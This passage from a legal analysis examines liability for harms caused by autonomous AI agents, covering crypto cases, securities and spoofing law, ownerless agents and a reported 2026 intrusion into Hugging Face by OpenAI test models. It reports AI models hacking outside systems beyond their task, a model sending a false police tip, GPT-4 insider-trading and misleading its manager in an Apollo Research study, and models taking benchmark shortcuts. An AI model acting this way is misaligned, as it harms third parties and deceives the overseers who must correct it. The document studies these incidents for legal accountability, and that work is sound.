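The appeal court sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who dismissed them for good on 2 March 2026. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* reports that the users had to show that the developers knew of these particular frauds and substantially assisted them. General warnings about scams did not prove this knowledge, and "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not assistance. The users also could not show that the developers had profited, because nobody had ever turned on the switch in the code that would have sent the developers' side part of each fee.

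The law made the issuers in *Risley* liable for the buyers' losses, but the buyers could not find them. This is not quite a responsibility gap, but the practical result is the same, and the requirement of actual knowledge would make it easy to reproduce with AI. A developer that knows in general that some users will run frauds with its agent, but never learns which ones, is in much the same position as Uniswap's developer. The appeal ruling does not bind later courts, because the judges issued it as a summary order.

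### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Unlike Ooki's token holders, the developers of Tornado Cash gave up their keys. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes users' money so that outsiders cannot follow it. A user might deposit 100 ether into a pool, receive a password, and later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least twenty of the contracts immutable. The project's DAO could change some optional features but not the pools.

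North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office sanctioned 37 of its smart contracts. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), Judge Don Willett of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The immutable contracts were not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them, according to the summary in Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). Willett accepted that the Treasury's concerns were legitimate but said that updating the Carter-era statute was a job for Congress.

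The ruling creates an awkward incentive for developers to give up control of their software. Ooki's members were exposed to liability because they kept control, while the Tornado Cash contracts escaped sanctions because their makers had irrevocably given it up. A developer could do the same to make an AI agent hard to regulate.

The holding applies only to immutable contracts under one sanctions statute, and the government can still act against the people who misuse them. Giving up the keys did not protect the developers. Prosecutors charged three of them, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the two more serious charges. An AI agent is less self-sufficient than a smart contract, because a large model needs expensive computers, and whoever rents them out can switch them off.

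### Who makes a false statement

The registration rules under which Ooki was held liable, and Lido may yet be, apply regardless of intent. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, forbids "any person" to make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Unlike the registration rules, it requires a claimant to show who made the statement and that this person meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

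In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The case concerned a management company that had allegedly helped to write misleading prospectuses for mutual funds that were legally separate from it. Justice Thomas compared the company to a speechwriter, who drafts words that someone else delivers.

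Suppose a listed company lets an AI agent answer investors' questions, and the agent tells them that the company has won a $50 million contract that does not exist. The company would most naturally count as the maker of that statement, because it chose to let the agent speak in its name and could have stopped it. Under *Janus*, the maker is whoever has authority over the statement, whether or not they exercised it, so it should not matter that no employee saw the answer. The developer resembles the speechwriter in *Janus*. It would be harder to classify if it kept the power to decide what the agent published and the company could not intervene.

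Identifying the maker of the statement does not complete the claim, because nobody at the company meant to deceive. Justice Breyer warned of a similar problem in his *Janus* dissent. If dishonest managers fooled an honest board into issuing a false prospectus, the managers would not be makers and the board would have no guilty intent. The Court narrowed that gap in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), which allows liability for knowingly spreading someone else's false statement as part of a fraud. That helps investors when a human acted dishonestly, but with the AI agent there may be no such human. Investors would then have to prove recklessness, for example by showing that the company left the agent running after it had invented contracts before.

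### Whose intent counts when a trading agent manipulates prices

When a program manipulates a market, courts can find the required intent in the person who commissioned it, without attributing a state of mind to the program. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them, usually to move the price in favor of the trader's real orders. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, made about $1.4 million in a few months of 2011 with programs that did this. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction, relying partly on the programmer's account of what Coscia had asked him to build.

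Developers have been harder to hold liable. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose firm had written software for another spoofer. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, and the government dropped the remaining counts after the jury could not agree on them. As in the Singaporean dispute over mispriced ether, the evidence concerned what particular people knew when they designed or ordered the program.

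An agent that learns its own strategy leaves no such evidence. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively and share higher profits, as a cartel would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Although the study concerns collusion and real markets are messier than the simulation, the results make it plausible that an agent rewarded only for profit could discover spoofing.

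Suppose a trading firm tells its agent to maximise profit, and within a month the agent is placing orders for 5,000 futures contracts and cancelling nearly all of them within a second. The orders are the firm's because they come from its account. The Commodity Exchange Act also treats the act of any "official, agent, or other person" working for a company within the scope of his employment as the company's own. These words do not fit software well, because "other person" implies that the official and the agent are persons too. Even if the rule did cover software, it would attribute only the agent's act to the firm, and spoofing also requires an intent to cancel.

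The CFTC could look for that intent in the firm's instructions, the agent's log and the compliance department. The instructions show none. The log might contain a line such as "cancel before fill", but, as with the log of the agent that bought the $66 printers, a court would probably not treat the software's text as the firm's own knowledge. The compliance department is the most promising source. High cancellation rates trigger alerts, and a manager who understood an alert and let the agent continue would have adopted the strategy. Before that, the firm could profit for a month from conduct that might send a human trader to prison, which is a responsibility gap in the criminal law, though a fairly short one if the firm's surveillance works.

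An AI agent's log may reveal more than its instructions do. In 2023 researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a struggling firm. When the model received a tip about an unannounced merger, it usually traded on it, even though it had been told that the firm disapproved of insider trading. It then generally gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its private notes sometimes acknowledged that the trade might be illegal, which would be close to a confession if a human trader had written them.

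Regulators have mostly relied on duties that firms can breach without intent. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them and take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. Brokers must supervise their business whatever tools they use, so FINRA could discipline a firm that failed to monitor an agent, without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. CFTC staff had similarly told firms a year earlier that their obligations are the same whether they build an AI system or buy one.

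In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their predictive software. Investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and the SEC can enforce part of it on proof of negligence alone. An adviser whose agent steers clients into funds that pay the adviser more could therefore face liability even if nobody designed the agent to do so. Supervision duties and negligence liability close much of the accountability gap for licensed firms, but they don't cover agents that no licensed firm operates.

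### Agents with no owner

An anonymous developer could release an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet and then destroy every key that could control it. The agent could rent its own computers, issue tokens, promote them and empty the pools. *Ooki DAO* involved a group of members, and *Lido* may involve partners with money, but this agent would have neither. A developer who released the agent to commit fraud would still be guilty of fraud, but a victim would first have to find the developer.

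One response is to make the agent a person, so that victims have a defendant. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this would be neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and the waqf, an Islamic endowment, but all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. She tests five liability doctrines, from agency law to strict liability, and finds that all fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer. Personhood alone would give the lawsuit "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

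The agent in the example has assets, at least until it spends them, so her point about money does not apply in every case. The other two points are stronger. A court could order the agent to stop and pay, but if the agent did not comply, there would be no director to hold in contempt.

A company might supply some of what bare personhood lacks. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows software to control one. A human forms a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the software decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company can own property, make contracts and be sued. State bans on AI personhood might not prevent this, since the company is the legal person. Ohio's bill, however, would void the appointment of an AI system as a director or officer.

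Critics doubt the last step works. Many states base their law on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override that rule, or that two companies can own each other. A court might well refuse to read the statute in a way its drafters never imagined.

Even if the device is valid, it would mostly help the founder, who could claim limited liability for what the software did, rather than victims. A victim would gain a named defendant and a registered agent, the person or firm that every such company must appoint to receive court papers. But the agent only forwards the papers, and the company may have nothing in its bank account. Wyoming, which has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, is more careful. It accepts a company managed by an algorithm only if its smart contracts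 can be changed, which would exclude anything like the Tornado Cash pools.

Registration instead requires a responsible human or company before the agent acts. Rajagopalan borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Each agent would have to be registered, identifiable, verified and backed by money or insurance, with records covering its whole lifecycle and a way to suspend it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a technical version in which every agent is a legal object tied to one or more identified persons. Software would check each act against the agent's legal authority as it happens, and the responsible person or a regulator could revoke that authority.

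Either scheme would work well for agents with honest owners, but those owners are usually easy to find already, and an anonymous developer would not register. Blycha and colleagues recognise that unregistered agents, especially ones that can copy themselves, would remain a danger, so they want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems. This moves the burden to businesses that the law can reach. If an exchange refused to convert an unregistered agent's ether into dollars, or a cloud company refused to rent it computers, that could stop the agent without anyone deciding its legal status. However, the agent could still use Uniswap, whose smart contracts let anyone trade.

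A court could also act directly against the money, as the government once did against the casks of wine. Alexander and colleagues point out that such an action works even when the owner is absent or unknown. *Van Loon* might prevent such an action against immutable code, but ether in a wallet is property by any ordinary test. In practice, though, only someone with the wallet's private key can move the ether. If the agent alone has the key, victims must wait until it sends the money to an exchange or another business that will obey a court order.

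## Hacking without a human hacker: the Hugging Face intrusion

Victims of an AI agent with no owner have nobody to sue. In the best-known break-in by AI agents, the agents' owner came forward within days and could easily pay damages, but American lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

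Other developers soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google also reported incidents, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House then told AI companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

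Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the published accounts of OpenAI's conduct "would read like a criminal indictment" if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Whether criminal law has a responsibility gap when the actor is an AI agent depends mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute.

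### "Whoever" and "legal or other entity"

The Act's offences begin with "whoever", which under the Dictionary Act includes companies, so OpenAI is a possible defendant. The Act also has its own definition of "person", which covers individuals, firms, corporations, educational and financial institutions, governmental entities and, finally, any "legal or other entity". That last phrase is looser than UETA's "any other legal or commercial entity". A lawyer could argue that an "other entity" need not be one the law already recognises, and that an AI model therefore qualifies.

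That argument would probably fail, as it would under the Dictionary Act, because courts usually interpret a catch-all in line with the items before it. Accepting it would also have the odd result that a model could sue someone who tampered with it, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows "any person" who suffers damage or loss to sue.

Treating the model as a legal person would do little for Hugging Face, but it might help a prosecutor. A corporation can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits in the course of his work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the model were both a person and an employee, a court might attribute its purpose of getting into Hugging Face to OpenAI. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Laurie Voss (2026) describes a commentary in Above the Law, a legal news site, that attributes the intent to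 the model. Voss replies that this amounts to granting the model personhood. The reply is convincing, because a court would have to go further than the judges in the Thaler cases were willing to, and also treat software as an employee.

### "Intentionally accesses"

The case against OpenAI is weakest on intent. The table sets out the offences in the Act that come closest to fitting.

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | Difficulty in a case against OpenAI |
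|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization | Nobody at the company appears to have intended the access |
| Damage by code or command, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending the code or command, and intending the damage | The company ran the models knowingly but did not intend damage |
| Reckless damage, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization, and recklessness about damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |
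| Damage and loss, § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization | Damage needs no mental element, but access still does |

According to Voss, nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the intrusion was over. Courts can sometimes combine what several employees know and attribute the total to their company, as the judges did in the case of State Farm's reinstated insurance policy. Here, combining employees' knowledge would not show that OpenAI knew of Hugging Face's involvement during the intrusion, because none of them knew of it then.

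The Justice Department's charging policy makes prosecution even harder. Johnson reports that it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these incidents under the present statute.

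The defence may get weaker with repetition. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the developer responsible for the first incident could claim not to have known what its product might do. Knowing that agents sometimes break into outside systems is different from intending a particular break-in, but criminal law often treats people as knowing a result when they are practically certain it will follow. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from the head of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the July test and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. A developer that repeated the test with the same safeguards could hardly claim to be surprised by the outcome.

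### "Without authorization"

Hugging Face had not allowed OpenAI's models into its private systems, so their access was plainly unauthorized. Whether the developer knew that is a separate question. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so its staff presumably believed that everything the models attacked was part of the test. Under the Justice Department's policy, that belief would be a good defence to a criminal charge, even if careless.

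### A graduate student's program and a Porsche update

Two older cases show how courts have treated people whose software did more damage than they intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anything, but the program spread faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction. It held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but did not have to prove he intended the harm.

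In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner claimed that the carmaker had accessed the vehicle's system through a remote software update and caused unintended damage. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, uses both cases to support a claim against an AI developer. The cases do rule out one possible defence, that the agent acted alone, since Morris was convicted even though he gave his program no further directions once it was running.

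On intent, however, both cases favour OpenAI, which had tried to keep its models away from outside machines. Morris designed his program to enter computers on which he had no account, and Porsche chose to send the update to its customers' cars. Both meant to reach those machines and were wrong only about what would happen next.

### An instruction that leaves the method open

Most users of AI agents are not testing them for hacking ability. Suppose a shop owner tells one to find out what a rival pays its suppliers, and the agent breaks into the rival's accounts. If the owner had told it to break in, he would be guilty in the ordinary way, with the agent as his instrument. His actual instruction is harder to classify because there are lawful ways to carry it out.

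Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that a court might ask whether the intrusion was a sufficiently foreseeable result of such an instruction. The law firm also points to wilful blindness, under which deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An owner who had read warnings about the agent, turned off its activity reports and told it not to explain its methods might meet this test, but one who expected the agent to read published price lists would not.

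Foreseeability alone probably cannot substitute for intent, because it is a test for negligence and the Act has no offence of negligent hacking. The rival may therefore have a better claim under ordinary negligence law than under the Act.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Cohen and colleagues put most weight on the offence of recklessly causing damage. They argue that a developer may recklessly disregard a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it with any connection to outside networks.

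There is real evidence that OpenAI was reckless. Voss points to a May paper by researchers from OpenAI and other institutions on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark used in the July test. One OpenAI model succeeded on 210 tasks, but 90 of these did not count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that its models would look for shortcuts. According to the same paper, the company's normal filters stopped the model before it took any action in 88.2% of runs and blocked every attempt to exploit a weakness. OpenAI ran the July test without those filters.

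The defence would answer that testing a model's capabilities requires removing safeguards, because a developer cannot measure what a model can do if it refuses to try. OpenAI had rules against this conduct and had isolated the test, and the failure of those precautions does not mean it took none. The paper had also shown models straying from the assigned weakness, which is a much smaller departure than breaking into another company. A jury could reasonably decide for either side.

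But a jury would have to find more than that OpenAI was reckless. Under the clause, the defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorization and, "as a result of such conduct", recklessly cause damage. *Morris* poses a problem for Cohen and colleagues here, because the Second Circuit did not require the government to prove intent to harm but still required it to prove intent to access.

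The doctrine of transferred intent would not help a prosecutor argue that OpenAI intended hacking and merely got the wrong victim. Under that doctrine, a man who shoots at one person and hits another is as guilty as if he had hit his target. But OpenAI intended its models to attack test systems that it was entitled to attack, so it had no guilty intent to transfer. Courts also resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

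Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence. Prosecutors can also use the analysis as evidence, since recklessness requires awareness of a risk and the document would prove that the company was aware.

### The right to sue

The Act also lets victims sue "the violator" for compensation or an injunction. A victim needs less proof than a prosecutor because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. But the victim must still prove a violation, including the same intentional access.

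The Act also bars claims under this section for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. Hugging Face's most natural complaint would be that OpenAI had built an inadequate test environment or an unsafe model, but OpenAI could reply that Congress had excluded that kind of claim. The bar does not prevent a victim from suing under state law.

Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing anyone. Voss reports that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. But a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. According to Liu, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law and seeks an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

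The California law may not avoid the problem of intent, because most of its offences require a person to access a system knowingly. The group may also have to show that it is entitled to sue over a break-in to computers it does not own. But an injunction is a sensible remedy to seek, because it would put OpenAI on notice. If the company's agents then broke into another system, a court could judge the company on whether it had obeyed the order instead of on its intent.

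### Amazon v. Perplexity and agents on an errand

When a user sends an agent to a website, someone intends the access, so the dispute is over whether it was authorized. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Customers willingly gave Comet their passwords, but Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the browser. Amazon says the access continued, and it sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent.

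In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because it thought some of Amazon's claims would probably succeed. The court reasoned that a customer's permission to enter her account did not give Perplexity Amazon's permission. This resembles the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept using Facebook members' logins after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction and, according to Voss, heard Perplexity's appeal in June. The appeal was still pending in late July.

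The decision is most useful for accountability because the court applied the Act to Perplexity without treating the software's autonomy as a gap in the law. Alston & Bird thinks courts in civil cases could therefore focus on the conduct and knowledge of the companies that build and supervise agents, rather than on whether a human directed each visit. But the decision offers little help with an agent that accesses systems against its developer's wishes, because Perplexity had built Comet to do what it did and wanted it to continue.

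It also leaves the user's position uncertain. Suppose a ticket site shows every visiting agent a notice that AI agents may not enter, and a woman's agent reads the notice and carries on. A human assistant who did this would know he was unwelcome, but the woman never saw the notice, so she probably lacks the required intent. The agent's provider is more exposed to liability if the site has also written to it, as Amazon wrote to Perplexity. If the only warning appeared on the page, the site would be asking a court to treat what software had read as something a person knew, as the wholesaler did with the log of the agent that bought $66 printers.

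### Tools, employees and the gap between them

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks that describing software as an actor helps companies avoid responsibility. At an event on 25 September, he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this the clearest message so far from a Trump administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

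Ferguson's example settles the case of a user who orders a break-in. It does not fit OpenAI well, because the company told its models to pass a test and they did something else. If a model is a tool, OpenAI cannot blame it, but the company could still argue that the tool malfunctioned. In a criminal court, that would probably be a better defence than blaming the model.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the tool view leaves a gap in liability. He told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, the company would have been automatically liable as the employer, but a model is not an employee. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly but not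 for one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models look more like the rough bouncer, since they were pursuing the company's goal by means it had forbidden. OpenAI would therefore be liable if the rule for employers applied to software.

Despite his remark about the indictment, Ohm told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might all apply to OpenAI. He said the difficulty lies in criminal statutes that depend on human intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants Congress to give consumers a right under the CFAA to sue developers and deployers for attacks by AI agents. Ohm also wants strict liability when an agent causes death or serious injury.

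Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, rejects the idea that the models went rogue. At a House hearing on 2 December, he said that people had "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives" and supervised the tests, and that the law can require them to do so with reasonable care. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Chilson urged Congress to use existing laws. Chilson is right that human decisions contributed to the intrusion, but the hacking statute does not punish people for making them carelessly, so his argument supports a negligence claim much better than a prosecution.

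### Attributing intent or doing without it

Legal scholars have proposed two ways round the missing intent. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, proposes attributing intent to the AI system's conduct. They argue that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, and has never treated it simply as a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm had to honour it, although he said he had been joking, because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Juries infer criminal intent from conduct, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

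The proposal works well for contracts, because under UETA the decision to use a program already supplies the necessary intention, but it is less persuasive for hacking. The man in Virginia signed the paper himself, and when courts convict a corporation they normally derive its intent from the acts and knowledge of its staff. A jury that inferred OpenAI's intent from the company's own conduct would see that it had tried to confine its models. To convict, the jury would have to infer the purpose from the models' behaviour and attribute it to the company. If courts always did this, a developer that had taken every possible precaution would be as guilty as one that had taken none. Gervais and Nay recognise the danger of "collapsing culpability into strict liability", and for criminal law they favour targeted offences of recklessness and endangerment.

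Under the objective standard that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin prefer, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have run this test with these safeguards, regardless of intent. The evidence about ExploitGym and OpenAI's filters would then be central. Under the present Act, most of that evidence concerns an element that matters only if the prosecution first proves intentional access.

An objective standard suits compensation better than punishment, because many people think it wrong to imprison someone for a mistake. Congress has nevertheless made negligence a crime in some dangerous fields. For example, a company that negligently discharges pollutants commits a federal offence under the Clean Water Act. Congress would have to add such an offence to the hacking statute, because judges could not do so by interpretation.

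### What the government has done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking prosecutions of anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Cohen and colleagues see the order as part of a heightened risk for developers. But the order cannot create an offence. The word "utilizes" also fits someone who uses AI to hack more closely than it fits someone whose AI hacks unexpectedly.

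Law enforcement officials seem to share that narrower view. According to ABC News, the FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, said the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and probably every other developer that reports an accident during testing.

The FTC has moved further. By the end of September it had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers their controls on agents and the incidents outside test environments. The agency has an advantage over prosecutors because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent. But to show that a practice is unfair, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim in July was a company.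 MLex (2026) reports similar doubts about state consumer laws, which some observers think are poorly suited to internal tests of products that were not on sale. Even so, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

Ferguson's opposition two years earlier to the FTC's action against Rytr may also come up. Rytr's writing tool could produce fake reviews, but Ferguson thought it wrong to penalise a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. That view is compatible with the investigation, since no outsider misused OpenAI's models. The investigation had produced no reported result by early December, when Chilson was still calling for more aggressive enforcement.

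Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the hacking statute. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the most detailed account of their AI Agent Accountability Act in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

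"Should have known" is a negligence standard, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as covering reckless design and reckless deployment, which would require awareness of the risk. In 葉's version of the operator's offence, the recklessness seems to belong to the agent, which has no legally recognised state of mind. This may come from the translation, and the offence would be clearer if it required the operator to be reckless.

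Under the negligence version, the case against OpenAI would be much simpler. The company knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The only serious dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. Anthropic would face the same question about the misconfigured tests. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further in civil cases by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

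Early reports differ on whether the senators had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. The bill had not become law by early December. At the House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison said he wanted to find out where existing laws are inadequate before considering new ones. Democrats promised investigations and new rules after they take control of the House in January.

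The senators' bill is confined to hacking, so even if Congress passes it, it would probably not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A police tip page invites anyone to write, so sending a message through it is hardly unauthorized access. A human who sends a false tip can be guilty of a separate crime, but usually only if he knows that it is false. Unless someone at Anthropic knew what the model was sending, nobody had that knowledge, so that crime would probably not cover the tip either.

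## Tort law: driverless cars and California's bar on blaming the AI

A person injured by an AI agent can sue under tort law, the part of civil law that covers injuries, without waiting for a prosecutor to prove a crime. Tort claims usually require less proof of anyone's state of mind than criminal charges do. But judges developed tort law for careless people and faulty goods, and an AI agent can hurt someone when nobody was careless and nothing was obviously faulty.

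Suppose a hotel puts an AI agent in charge of its boilers and tells it to cut the gas bill. The agent lowers the hot-water tank from 140°F to 110°F. This saves gas but lets Legionella bacteria multiply, and a guest catches Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia. The hotel had bought a well-reviewed agent and followed the developer's instructions.

### Three routes to compensation

The guest would probably start with negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. The guest would have to show that the hotel owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of injury.

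Hotels clearly owe their guests a duty of care, and Legionnaires' disease is a well-known hazard of warm water. Carelessness is harder for the guest to prove, because she must identify something a person did or failed to do. Perhaps a manager should have set a minimum temperature or read the agent's log. If she can prove a lapse like that, the agent's autonomy hardly matters, but she loses if the hotel did everything a reasonable hotel would have done.

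She would have an easier case if a maintenance worker had carelessly turned the tank down, because the hotel would be liable as his employer however well it had trained him. An employer's liability does not cover software unless courts extend agency law to it. This could leave a responsibility gap, where nobody is liable for an illness caused by software even though the hotel would be liable if a worker had caused it in the same way.

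She could also sue the developer for selling a defective product. In American law a seller can be liable for a defect even if it took every possible care. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Manufacturing flaws rarely arise in software, because every copy is the same. For an unsafe design, many courts require proof that a reasonable alternative, such as a built-in minimum temperature, would have prevented the injury. This is close to asking whether the developer was careless, and proving it for a general-purpose model would take expensive experts. American courts also disagree about whether software on its own is a "product".

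### When "driver" meant a human being

Driverless cars forced lawmakers to deal with these problems early, beginning with the word "driver". Federal equipment standards use the word to specify where carmakers must put controls and warning lights. The regulations define a driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Google wanted to build a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and in November 2015 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, how such a car could comply.

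In *Google -- compiled response to 12 Nov 15 interp request* (2016), NHTSA decided that because no occupant could drive Google's car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" drove it, which meant the software.

That step was fairly safe, though it looks bold beside *Mohamad*, where the Supreme Court limited "individual" to human beings. The driver in these standards has no duties, and the word mostly determines where equipment goes. The manufacturer must certify that its cars meet the standards and keep them free of safety defects, so calling the software a driver excused nobody. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx made the same point when the letter came out. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes his statement that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that their vehicles meet federal standards.

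NHTSA gave Google only part of what it wanted. The brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA pointed out that the software had no feet or hands. The agency also had no test for whether a warning light was "visible" to a computer. It told Google to seek exemptions or wait for new rules, and it limited its interpretation to the design Google had described.

The definition of "driver" matters more in traffic law because the driver is the person who gets the ticket. Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody inside. According to Newsday (2025), the department posted that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", and the officers reported the "glitch" to Waymo instead. A sergeant said officers could leave a parking ticket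 on any car but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) agreed that such citations had to go to a licensed person, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

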